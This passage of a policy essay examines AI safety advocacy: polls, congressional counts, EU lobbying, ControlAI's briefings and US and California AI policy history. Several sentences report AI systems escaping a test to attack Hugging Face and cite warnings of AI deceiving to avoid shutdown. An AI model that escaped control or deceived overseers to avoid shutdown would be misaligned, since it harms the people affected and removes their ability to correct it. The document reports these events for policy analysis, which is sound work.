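The "power" room raises an ethical problem because it might cause the backfire that the researchers fear. To limit the harm, they could give its members the full briefing a week later, after recording their first requests for bills, but this would end the long-term comparison with the room that heard both messages. The comparison room could still wait two years for its briefing.

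The results would help replace a guess in the break-even calculation. Under the calculation's illustrative figures, a briefing would be worthwhile if it produced at least four new supporters of limits for every ten new supporters of racing. But state legislators can't launch a national AGI project, and the defence officials who could are too few and too hard to reach for an experiment of this size.

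Advocacy groups could run a smaller test at almost no cost. A group such as ControlAI that plans to contact 300 parliamentarians could randomly choose which 150 to approach first, and compare the two halves before contacting the rest. The group should count speeches and written questions about AI, including those that call for the country to build it faster. Signatures on the group's own statement would be a poor measure, because politicians who haven't heard of the statement can't sign it.

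## What officials and the public believe, and who meets them

Several groups already track what politicians say about advanced AI and whom they meet, and pollsters regularly survey Americans about AI. Most Americans say AI is moving too fast, but few legislators have said much in public about losing control of it. Campaigners produced several of these figures and sometimes cite them as evidence for more than the figures measure.

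### Members of Congress

By mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress (about 7 per cent) had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, according to Segerie's *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. A week later Segerie gave the total as 39, with 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats, perhaps because Bernie Sanders, an independent, was left out. Segerie credits the count to "AIPN", apparently the AI Policy Network. According to Legis1, the network lobbies Congress to prepare for AGI, which gives it an interest in showing that concern is spreading.

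Segerie does not explain what counts as discussing AGI, and remarks at a House hearing in June 2025 show why that matters. According to the hearing transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025), Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix*, described a rogue AI army that had escaped human control, and then warned that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI". Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of its systems, as Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports. A simple count would treat these remarks alike, although a listener could take Krishnamoorthi's as a reason to build AGI before China does.

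Segerie also says that the total doubles about every 5.5 months, which does not fit his own starting point of five members in early 2023. At that rate, the total would have doubled seven times in the roughly 40 months to mid-2026, reaching 640. Growing from five members to 40 takes only three doublings, or one about every 13 months. The faster rate must describe a shorter period or a different measure.

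*What Washington Says About AGI* describes another count, which cost a few hundred dollars. One language model searched the web for statements on AI by every member of Congress. A second model scored how seriously each member took AGI, how much they worried about a threat to humanity, and how much they focused on China. The first model found no substantial statements by 151 members. The post names 21 members who take AGI seriously, ten from each party plus Sanders. It describes seven of them (six Republicans and a Democrat) as caring mostly or only about losing a race with China.

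These seven matter for the dispute about backfire because they seem to have accepted that AGI is possible and concluded that their country should hurry. The count can't show whether a briefing led them to that conclusion. The post says the scores are noisy, although its author checked many of the quotations and found few errors. A commenter who had recently started working in politics warned that a member can speak well about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it. Segerie himself counts only about three members who push for safety even when they lose something by doing so.

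Members often have other worries about AI. According to an AP report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Min, members at a House gathering in April 2026 raised federal workers' use of chatbots, fake pornography and energy use. One member feared that a model might stop American forces from killing because it had formed its own view of what is moral, which is nearly the opposite of asking for more safeguards.

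The tracker's total has probably risen since the summer. In September a researcher left Anthropic and publicly accused it and OpenAI of racing irresponsibly. Rozen reported for Reuters that the response in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings and included members who seldom engage forcefully with AI policy. A confidential survey of members and their staff would be better evidence of belief than any count of statements, because it could include people who worry in private.

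### What Americans tell pollsters

In polls of the public, every respondent at least answers the same question. Three organisations asked whether AI was moving too fast: Pew Research Center, in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), YouGov (2026), and the AP-NORC Center, whose results appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about regulation. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) report polls that also covered competition with China.

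| Poll | Dates | Who answered | Question, in paraphrase | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | US adults | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
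| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens | Has the government done enough to regulate AI? | 65% too little |
| YouGov | 9–11 May 2026 | Americans | How fast is AI advancing? | 71% too fast, 2% too slowly |
| CBS News | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | Several, on risks, China and pace | Most worry that AI will act on its own to harm people; very few want it stopped completely |
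| AP-NORC | September 2026 | US adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The finding that about two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast looks solid, since three pollsters reached similar figures with slightly different questions. It is less clear whether this opinion follows party lines. In a YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans held it, while AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans did. Republicans may have moved towards Trump's position over the summer, but two polls by different organisations can't establish that. CBS News also found in September that views did not closely follow party.

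Poll answers about China depend heavily on the question asked. Fox made voters choose between caution and speed, and most chose caution. CBS's respondents generally wanted AI to slow down, but most also said the United States must develop it faster than China. A politician could quote the Fox poll to support a limit on training, and the CBS poll to oppose a limit that applied only to American companies. The CBS result is discouraging for groups that want a complete halt, although people might answer differently about a halt that also applied to China.

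About eight in ten people told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said this about protecting workers, about half about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. People rated each goal separately, so nobody had to say how much growth or how many jobs they would give up for human control.

Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In the Fox News poll, 28 per cent chose the technology industry itself, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. A legislator who wants a new federal agency can therefore cite broad support for regulation, but not for federal oversight.

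Polls commissioned by advocates deserve more suspicion, though at least one came close to what independent pollsters found later. In August 2023, Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported a YouGov poll of 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. It found that 72 per cent wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. The 72 per cent who wanted AI to slow down can't be compared directly with the 64 per cent who later said it was too fast, because the questions were different, so these figures don't show that concern has fallen. Fox's own series is better evidence of a trend. It found that the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI rose by 7 points in two years, to 63 per cent.

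### What voters name without a prompt

Voters can worry about AI without giving it much weight in an election. According to figures Segerie collected, 47 per cent of Americans told YouGov in June 2025 that AI would harm society, up from 34 per cent six months earlier. But when Gallup asked people to name the country's most important problem in their own words, only about 1 per cent said AI. Segerie adds that AI was missing from Pew's ranking of 24 national problems in February 2025, but this is weak evidence about the public because people could not choose a problem that Pew left off its list.

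People asked about AI can express alarm without downgrading any other concern, but people asked to name a single problem must rank AI against prices, immigration and health care. The open question may also miss some anger about AI, since a person who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill might say "prices". The earlier figures also predate the cyberattacks by AI agents and the data-centre campaigns of 2026. Segerie thinks the number of people who name AI unprompted is still low but rising fast.

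People who worry about AI tend to worry about its less extreme effects. In August 2024, Pew found 66 per cent of respondents highly concerned about misinformation and 56 per cent about job losses. In June 2025, YouGov found 43 per cent concerned about extinction. The wording and dates differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Americans on AI, a newer survey series run by advocates, found that 77 per cent thought AI behaving in ways its developers did not intend was likely or already happening. This could include minor failures, such as a chatbot giving a rude answer, so it does not necessarily show that people expect a catastrophe.

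*On the Razor's Edge*, a 2025 report by Seismic, suggests connecting these worries through "issue bundling". As Segerie summarises it, people may come to care about AI risk through something they already care about, such as jobs or mental health, and only then be ready to hear about catastrophe. A related paper gives three reasons why a direct warning about extinction may fail: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't relate the danger to their own lives.

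This is plausible, but a popular worry may be a poor place to start. According to a policy advocate who commented on Segerie's post, people in the Social Change Lab trial raised job losses first when unprompted, but a different harm made them readiest to act. In the same trial, reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. A campaign could therefore choose a worry clearly connected to loss of control, even if fewer people mention it unprompted.

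### Who gets meetings in Brussels

Public concern does not give safety researchers equal access to officials. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Companies and trade associations had 84 of them, including ten for Google, while civil society had 12 and academics and research institutes had one. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its count, published in November, does not cover the full year.

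The count also leaves out many officials. Transparency International's EU office added meetings with Commission managers to its lobbying database only in April 2025 (Kergueno, 2025, *New data, more corporate access?*), so earlier figures probably cover just the commissioners and their closest advisers. The staff who drafted the AI Act may have met a different mix of people.

Corporate Europe Observatory found a smaller imbalance in the European Parliament. By 12 October 2023, members had registered 277 meetings on AI that year, of which 185 (67 per cent) were with industry. Industry's share was up from 56 per cent in 2019 to 2022, while civil society's fell from 13 to about 10 per cent. The count covered only meetings whose registered title or subject mentioned AI, in any language, so it would have missed a conversation about AI at a meeting labelled "digital policy". The busiest month was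 March, when leading members proposed strict duties for systems like ChatGPT. Companies had the most to lose from such duties, which explains part of the imbalance.

Safety researchers probably had even less access than civil society's share suggests. Corporate Europe Observatory itself argues that talk of existential risk helped the companies by getting them meetings with politicians and distracting from present harms. Many of the 12 civil-society meetings may therefore have had nothing to do with loss of control. Companies could also put more work into their requests. Meta, for example, sent EU governments a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions.

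### What organisations told the United Nations

Responding to a written consultation is easier than getting a meeting with a commissioner. The UN Global Dialogue on AI received 1,534 submissions, which Segerie searched for exact terms. "Cyber" appeared in 518, "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" in 15 each, and "takeover" in one. He concluded that almost nobody talks about existential risk, even among organisations that care enough about AI governance to take part.

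A reader objected that many submissions described the danger in different words. The reader asked a language model to check each submission for loss of control, serious misalignment or similar concerns, and it flagged 108, or 7 per cent. For instance, in passages that don't use the word "takeover", the African Union warned that AI might use deception to avoid being shut down, and MIRI described systems that their developers could not predict or correct.

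Segerie replied that loss of control is not the same as existential risk. His own software had tagged 64 submissions as discussing AI that pursues its own goals. He used another model to reread them and found that about nine, or 0.6 per cent of all submissions, mentioned extinction, human disempowerment or something comparable. Most of the disagreement comes from the different definitions, but Segerie may also have missed some submissions, because he checked only 64 and the reader had found 108.

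The 7 per cent figure is better for judging whether a UN official will come across the idea that people might lose control of AI, and the figure below 1 per cent for judging how many organisations openly say that this could end in extinction. Both depend on a language model's reading, and neither comes with an error rate. Two people could check the 7 per cent figure in an afternoon by reading 100 submissions chosen at random. If it is right, they should find about seven examples, and the chance of finding none is less than one in a thousand.

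### Researchers and advocates

Segerie's estimate of 3.6 researchers for every advocate comes from *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), by Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. It estimates that American AI governance has the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates. Green-Lowe had an interest in showing that advocacy was understaffed, and the decimal places make his personal estimates look more exact than they are.

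The ratio of research to advocacy also depends on how one classifies people who do both. If the researchers spent a tenth of their time briefing officials, and that time counted as advocacy, the ratio would fall from 3.6 to 2.4.

The field's total size may matter more than the ratio. Green-Lowe's figures add up to about 258 full-time workers in the United States. Segerie cites a Corporate Europe Observatory figure that the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists worked on the EU's digital laws in 2025, more than the European Parliament's 720 members. The comparison is rough because those lobbyists cover much more than AI. But even if every American governance researcher became an advocate, the field could not hold as many meetings as the industry does, so it would have to choose carefully which officials to see.

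## What people who approach governments report

Meetings teach advocates and advisers things that surveys miss, such as what makes a legislator lose interest, though they often write with donors in mind. They describe several methods, which differ greatly in cost.

| Method | What people do | Main cost | Easiest result to count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Briefing legislators | Request meetings, explain the danger, ask for public support, then return with a bill | A few full-time advisers | Signatures |
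| Working with institutions | Advise officials on tests and official texts, mostly in private | Experienced staff who stay for years | Invitations and wording in documents |
| Lobbying with model bills | Draft a law, look for sponsors and keep the text ready for a crisis | A permanent office in the capital | Meetings and sponsors |
| Fellowships | Select and train specialists, then pay them to work in government offices | Salaries | Placements |
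| Government posts | Join an agency and run its tests or write its policy | Time away from research | Tests and published policies |
| Election spending | Choose candidates and buy advertising | Millions of dollars | Races won |

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI is a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide. It began approaching British parliamentarians in autumn 2024, when it had no contacts among them. Its advisers emailed them to offer a 45-minute briefing and wrote again to those who did not reply. They asked everyone they briefed to sign a public statement and suggest a colleague to contact.

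García Martínez (2025) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that about one in three had signed by May 2025. In a later report, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez writes that the first ten supporters were the hardest to win. Their number then grew steadily to between 40 and 50, after which supporters began introducing their colleagues. By February 2026 ControlAI had given 140 first briefings, all but 14 of them to parliamentarians in person, and had more than 100 supporters.

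In a later assessment, lgonza and a co-author counted 125 signatures as of 5 May 2026, including 32 from members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Both declare a conflict of interest because they belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI. They say about three people did the British briefings, out of a total staff of 9 to 15. Three people working for 16 months make four years of work, or about 31 signatures per year of work. Assuming an adviser costs £80,000 a year, each signature cost about £2,600. Counting a whole staff of 12 raises that to about £10,000, although some of them worked on other countries or on publicity.

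The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest, recruiting 94 parliamentarians a year. That rate counts from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September, which lowers it to 75. The closest rival, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership, recruited 87 members of the House of Commons in a year, whereas only about half of ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster sat in the Commons. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, recruited 246 parliamentarians in five and a half years with one or two people on parliamentary work. That is 22 to 45 per person per year, a range that includes ControlAI's own rate per person. ControlAI's result is impressive for a group that started without contacts on an unfamiliar subject, but it does not clearly beat the best of the other campaigns.

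The share of newly briefed politicians who signed rose to about 48.5 per cent. At that rate, some 160 meetings would account for roughly 80 signatures. Many of the remaining 45 or so must have come from people who signed by email or before their meeting began. These people may have heard about the campaign from colleagues, as ControlAI hoped, or become worried for other reasons. García Martínez names two, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development.

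Two debates in the House of Lords followed in January 2026. In March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to add emergency powers to shut down data centres and AI models. In September he introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to back the bill, but the government refused (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

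British MPs probably would not have proposed this particular bill without ControlAI. It is much less clear that they would have ignored dangerous AI, because the bill came two months after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the company Hugging Face. The campaign also mostly reached people who do not run the government. Lgonza and the co-author count at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

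### The campaign in Canada

Samuel Buteau, a former AI safety researcher at the Mila institute in Quebec, leads ControlAI's work in Canada. ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 members of Parliament and senators there in just over nine months, which is over a quarter of both chambers. It had only one employee in Canada in March 2026, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026). Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, also credits its work with a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence.

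ControlAI's staff gave evidence to two committees in each chamber of Canada's Parliament. Connor Leahy told a House of Commons committee that Canada should prevent the development of superintelligence on its soil, according to the official record. Gabriel Alfour, who had helped found ControlAI, spoke next. Leahy later appeared before the Senate as the group's US director. Other witnesses at the hearings included Malo Bourgon of MIRI and the physicist Max Tegmark, who also fear superintelligence. The hearings gave legislators a detailed account of the danger, but several witnesses came from a small circle of people who already agreed with one another.

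Signatures are also harder to interpret in Canada, where Martin Champoux signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois MPs. His signature carries more political weight than one backbencher's, but it does not show that ControlAI persuaded each MP.

### CeSIA's work with officials

CeSIA, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's think tank in France, does more of its work in private. It is helping the EU's AI Office develop tests for harmful manipulation by AI, and it gives talks to international bodies. Segerie writes in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that CeSIA was, as far as he knows, the first organisation to present on loss of control at three major international institutions. Senior people had often told him that an institution was "already covered", which sometimes meant that one person had given one talk there in 2023.

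If nobody else was about to give those talks, the officials would probably not have heard one without CeSIA. That is a stronger case for having made a difference than most campaigners have, but it shows only that officials heard the argument, not that it influenced them. The most recent G7 ministerial declaration that Segerie discusses mentioned cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but not loss of control. However, officials can use an adviser's wording without credit, so private work may achieve more than anyone can prove.

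### The Center for AI Policy

Thomas Larsen's 2022 post on buying time hardly mentioned governments, but soon afterwards he founded the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) in Washington. In 2024 CAIP published a model bill that would have required developers of the most advanced AI to obtain federal licences. Its staff urged Congress to pass the bill immediately, though they did not expect it to. They mainly wanted to have a finished bill that congressional offices had already heard of when a crisis came.

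Jason Green-Lowe, who succeeded Larsen as director, described how little some offices knew. García Martínez quotes him as saying that at least five offices were surprised to learn in December 2024 that existing whistleblower laws did not protect employees of AI developers. The next spring, the director of a district office asked Green-Lowe for material explaining what a data centre was. An advocate can help such offices without changing anyone's view of extinction risk.

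CAIP ran out of money and closed in 2025, about a year before AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Segerie thought its strategy was sound and its numbers were impressive, and does not know why funders let it close. They may have doubted its methods, feared that it would make AI safety a partisan cause, or preferred to fund research. Its closure shows that a group planning to wait for a crisis needs funding that lasts until one arrives. It is not evidence that lobbying fails, because Congress had not yet faced the kind of crisis CAIP was preparing for.

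### Fellows and government scientists

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical knowledge and pays them to work as fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The host office chooses its fellow and gets an expert without paying for one. Horizon can count placements, but it is hard to trace a sentence in a bill to one fellow. Some offices would have found similar help anyway, because the American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973.

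In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon's early money came largely from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the AI safety movement. Critics said the programme directed Congress's attention towards distant catastrophes and licensing rules that might suit the leading developers. Horizon replied that it did not tell fellows what to think. Both claims could be true, because a funder can influence an office by choosing its fellows without instructing them. Publishing the funding and letting offices reject candidates reduce this problem but do not remove it.

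Other researchers take government jobs. In 2024 Paul Christiano, who had helped invent a standard method of training chatbots, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Before his appointment, the press reported that some staff at the institute's parent agency objected to his links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and funds much AI safety work. The following year, the Trump administration renamed the institute, dropping the word "safety".

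Dean Ball, who is wary of early regulation, worked at the White House for several months in 2025 and helped write the AI Action Plan, which supported research into understanding and controlling AI systems. Someone else might have included that passage, but a person drafting the plan can add it without persuading a colleague to take a meeting. However, that person usually can't criticise the finished plan in public.

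### Election money and Alex Bores

Leading the Future, a network of political action committees funded by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million, according to Transformer. It opposes candidates it considers too keen on regulation. At $150,000 a year per person, $75 million would pay for 500 years of full-time work briefing legislators. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

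Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a New York assemblyman, had sponsored the state's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. Advertisements attacked him over his former employer, Palantir, and its work for the immigration authorities. That subject was more likely than AI regulation to anger Democratic primary voters. Bores used the attacks to raise money, and groups on the other side of the AI debate spent money to help him.

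The primary had several well-known candidates, so its result is poor evidence of what voters think about AI rules or of what either side's money achieved. The spending may matter more to politicians elsewhere. A state legislator deciding whether to sponsor a safety bill now knows that doing so could draw heavy spending against them, and perhaps also spending in their support. Any such effect would be hard to measure, because nobody can count the bills that legislators decide not to write.

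### When to mention extinction

ControlAI's statement begins by saying that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called for action on "the risk of extinction from AI". Several MPs and their staff who saw a draft predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez kept it, reasoning that it was what the experts believed and that advocates should tell every audience the same thing. The advisers show legislators the list of people who signed the original warning before explaining it, so that legislators don't have to take the claim on the word of a stranger from a campaign group.

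More than 100 signatures show that the prediction was wrong, but not that a milder statement would have attracted fewer. Signing commits a politician to less than campaigners sometimes suggest. Signatories report what experts have said about extinction, warn that superintelligence would threaten security, and ask the government to keep an existing promise to regulate. An MP could agree with all of that and still think extinction very unlikely. The later letter supporting a ban is stronger evidence, because its signatories asked for something the government had not promised.

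Other groups prefer to gain an official's trust first. About ten organisations sent an international consultation a joint submission that named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. Most had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, but they worried that officials who disagreed about one risk would stop reading. CeSIA spent two weeks deciding whether to sign, then sent its own version that named the risks. Segerie also regrets letting someone persuade him to remove the page about risks from CeSIA's website. He still accepts that an adviser may sometimes leave catastrophe out of a first meeting, for example when an official can adopt a useful measure without believing in catastrophic risk.

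Cyberattacks and biological weapons are easier topics to start with because governments already have departments for them. The G7 declaration fits this view, although that could also be because those subjects have more experts speaking for them. But officials may never get past these topics, as Segerie found after the Mythos alarm. An adviser who starts with cyberattacks could mention loss of control in the same meeting.

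### Explaining a worldview or asking for one thing

ControlAI explains its view of the world before it talks about policy, because it wants politicians to be able to defend their support in their own words. Its advisers say, for example, that developers grow AI systems from data rather than write their behaviour line by line. Halfway through one explanation, a parliamentarian interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", and García Martínez now mentions possible actions much earlier.

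In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposes measures that reduce AI risks and also serve an aim the government already has. For instance, preparing for a major cyberattack would improve a government's ability to notice signs of worse dangers. She insists that the second benefit must be real and that advocates should not disguise a safety policy as something else. She also recommends continuing to argue for safety and keeping more ambitious proposals ready for a moment of alarm.

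Whether to offer specific legislative text or explain the reasoning behind it depends partly on the listener. An aide who has to amend a bill by Friday needs a clause, while a minister who will handle AI for three years needs to understand why the clause matters. Green-Lowe's whistleblower example suits a meeting with the aide, because an official can support whistleblower protections without accepting a forecast about superintelligence, whereas a ban on superintelligence makes little sense to someone who has not heard that forecast.

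### Technical experts and advocates

CeSIA both builds tests for a regulator and campaigns. A regulator may value a tester who seems to have no favourite law, and a company will look for any sign that the tester wanted it to fail. But an expert who describes a danger but won't recommend anything leaves the recommendation to lobbyists. García Martínez says parliamentarians trust people who admit where their expertise ends and say how sure they are. Advocates can do this too, as Buteau's move from research to ControlAI suggests, provided legislators know which role the speaker has.

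One organisation can publish test results without making a request, and another can cite them in a proposal. This division of work loses credibility if both organisations depend on the same donor and do not disclose it.

### Parties and coalitions

García Martínez expected meetings with Labour politicians to feel different from meetings with Conservatives, but found that a legislator's background and seniority mattered more than party. American advocates face a deeper party divide. ControlAI describes its American work as strictly non-partisan, and Miotti says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that it has shared a draft bill with offices of both parties. But the ban that became public was sponsored by Bernie Sanders and a Democrat. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) attacked it as government control designed in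 Britain, and pointed to ControlAI's support from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

Working with one party can be quicker when that party is in power, but the gains can disappear when it loses. Green-Lowe argued that this approach was a mistake with Biden's executive order, because no Republican had to endorse it and Trump could reject it as a Democratic policy. He advised groups to support only bills with sponsors from both parties. In a British example from lgonza's comparison, the Conservative Environment Network recruited more than 130 Conservative MPs but had 49 left after the party's defeat in 2024.

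People who favour a broad coalition think that even two friendly political parties will not act without pressure from voters. John Sherman of the AI Risk Network imagines an Ohio family with a parent who worries about work, a teenager who confides in a chatbot and a data centre being built behind the school. He wants the movement to welcome all of them. Anton Leicht fears that such an "omnicause" would stop demanding action on extinction risk, because a law about children or data centres could satisfy most of its members. Sherman's career shows another risk. The Center for AI Safety parted with him about two weeks after hiring him, when recordings emerged of him talking about people burning down AI laboratories. He said he regretted the language.

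British evidence supports both briefing legislators and mobilising the public. ControlAI's subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to British politicians, which directly produced an estimated five to ten signatures. Briefings were far better at recruiting supporters. But Friends of the Earth won the 2008 Climate Change Act with about 200,000 people writing to their MPs and more than 100 organisations behind it. Greenpeace later collected 223,737 pledges from voters, with only modest effects in Parliament. Mass campaigns help most when they press for one named law, which advocates who have already briefed legislators can supply.

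### A briefing with a legislator's aide

Suppose a researcher who tests AI models gets 30 minutes in December 2026 with an aide to a member of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress begins, so its sponsors may soon revise it. The researcher wants the member to propose a definition of "loss of control", which the bill uses as a reporting trigger but doesn't define.

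To prepare, she reads the member's speeches on AI and finds that he often talks about protecting hospitals from hackers. She asks a colleague from his district to come and take notes. They prepare one page with a draft definition, one real incident and an estimate of what reporting would cost a company. The definition covers a model that enters a computer system without permission or keeps acting after an operator tells it to stop. They agree that it must cover models used only inside a company, but that they could accept a longer reporting deadline. This takes the two of them about ten hours.

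They check every figure. A volunteer's *Cheat Sheet* for such meetings sensibly recommends testing new arguments on staff, who are frank about what works. But it describes García Martínez's British briefings as congressional, an error an aide could quickly catch.

The researcher asks what the aide already knows and how much time he has. She then takes about five minutes to explain that developers train models without being able to predict everything the models will do, and to describe the Hugging Face attack. She says plainly that many experts fear much more capable systems could permanently escape control and kill everyone, and that others disagree. She also says that her definition would only help people notice early signs. Within ten minutes, she hands over the page and asks whether the member would propose the wording. She leaves the rest of the time for questions.

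The aide may say that ChatGPT cannot even write a decent speech. The researcher can agree that it often disappoints, then return to what the agents did at Hugging Face. If the aide suspects company bosses of exaggerating to attract investors, she can point out that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers, and that some employees risked valuable shares to do the same. The aide may also assume that a company's board would stop anything dangerous. García Martínez responds to this by asking whether boards always prevent harm.

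He might also say that any rule helps China. The researcher can reply that her request would slow American companies very little, because it only defines which incidents they report. She can admit that a pause would raise a harder question. The best objection is that her wording would flood officials with reports of trivial faults. She should take it seriously and propose that companies report serious incidents immediately and summarize the rest every quarter. If she can't say which incidents should count as serious, she should promise an answer by a specific date.

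**Follow-up.** That afternoon she emails the aide the draft text, the answer she promised and a two-sentence summary he can forward. She also asks who handles the bill for a member of the other party. If the aide does not reply, she writes again after a week, and again before the committee meets, without complaining. She records what the office did, including whether it sent the text to the lawyers who draft legislation, and records a friendly meeting that leads to no action as no action.

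### Who keeps the score

Most people who count these methods' successes work for the campaigns or want them to grow. lgonza and a co-author gave ControlAI a chance to comment on their assessment before publishing it. Failures are usually poorly documented. CAIP's is an exception because its director wrote at length about the work as the money ran out.

None of these methods has a comparison group either. The share of British politicians who signed after a briefing rose from a third to nearly half, perhaps because the advisers improved, because early supporters made signing feel safer, or because AI became more alarming. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes 16 questions that US Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. A group that had briefed his office the week before might have credited its briefing for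 the letter, even if he would have sent it anyway.

Campaigners can count supporters every week, but their effect on decisions is harder to measure because a changed decision may take years to appear and have many causes. They could measure it better by writing down, before each meeting, what they expect the politician to do about a particular bill, and asking someone outside the campaign to check later. ControlAI, for example, could count how many of the British politicians who support it voted for an AI restriction that their party leaders opposed.

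## What moved decisions in the United States, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 American politicians have issued and revoked rules on AI, renamed the agency that tests it, and fought over whether states may regulate it. Accounts of these decisions rarely isolate one cause, but they often show that the people who made the decisions had different reasons from the people who drafted the text. Three alarming incidents in 2026 led to many bills but, by early December, no federal law on frontier models, although many safety researchers had hoped that such an incident would persuade governments to act.

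### Biden's executive order and its revocation

President Biden's order of October 2023, which made developers report large training runs and safety tests, had several causes. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports that Biden thought the government had acted too late on social media. His science advisers discussed AI at two meetings, and he questioned executives and civil-society groups. He saw fake images of himself and his dog, and watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. His deputy chief of staff said the film gave him "plenty more to worry about". Companies had already made voluntary safety commitments, while trade unions and civil rights groups wanted the order to deal with present harms. Good Morning America reported that Barack Obama consulted companies, advocates and academics for the administration.

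Biden's alarm helps explain why he issued an order, but not why it contained a reporting duty for the largest models. Some of the best evidence on that comes from an opponent, Senator Ted Cruz, who in September 2024 asked the think tank RAND to explain its part in the drafting. His letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) cites a Politico report that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section on safety. Cruz also wrote that the order adopted all six recommendations a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks earlier. RAND said it had only provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz wanted to show improper influence, so he had a reason to overstate RAND's role. But RAND's chief executive had acknowledged that it helped, so researchers supplied at least some of the text.

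Opponents attacked the same connection. Cruz pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risks, and that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic. He accused the order's supporters of protecting large AI companies and policing speech. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* fairly points out that Matheny's links to another think tank while he was in government do not show that its donors dictated his opinions.

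The Republican platform had promised the revocation two months before Cruz's letter, so the letter did not cause it. Technology investors were also gaining influence over Trump's plans. The Daily Herald's *The tech billionaires who helped ban TikTok want to write AI rules* describes a lobbying network that grew out of a dinner for lawmakers and Silicon Valley insiders and that favoured strong American technology as a weapon against China. Party loyalty, business interests and rivalry with China all favoured revocation, so it is unclear from Trump's decision which mattered most. In April 2024, a RAND paper had warned that a new president could overturn the order and recommended that Congress legislate.

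### California after the veto

California allows a better comparison, because the same governor considered two bills by the same author. The first, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and eight Californian members of Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered models according to their size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything dangerous.

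Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, rewrote another bill, SB 53, to follow the report. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it that September. The new law left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its provision for lawsuits over catastrophes.

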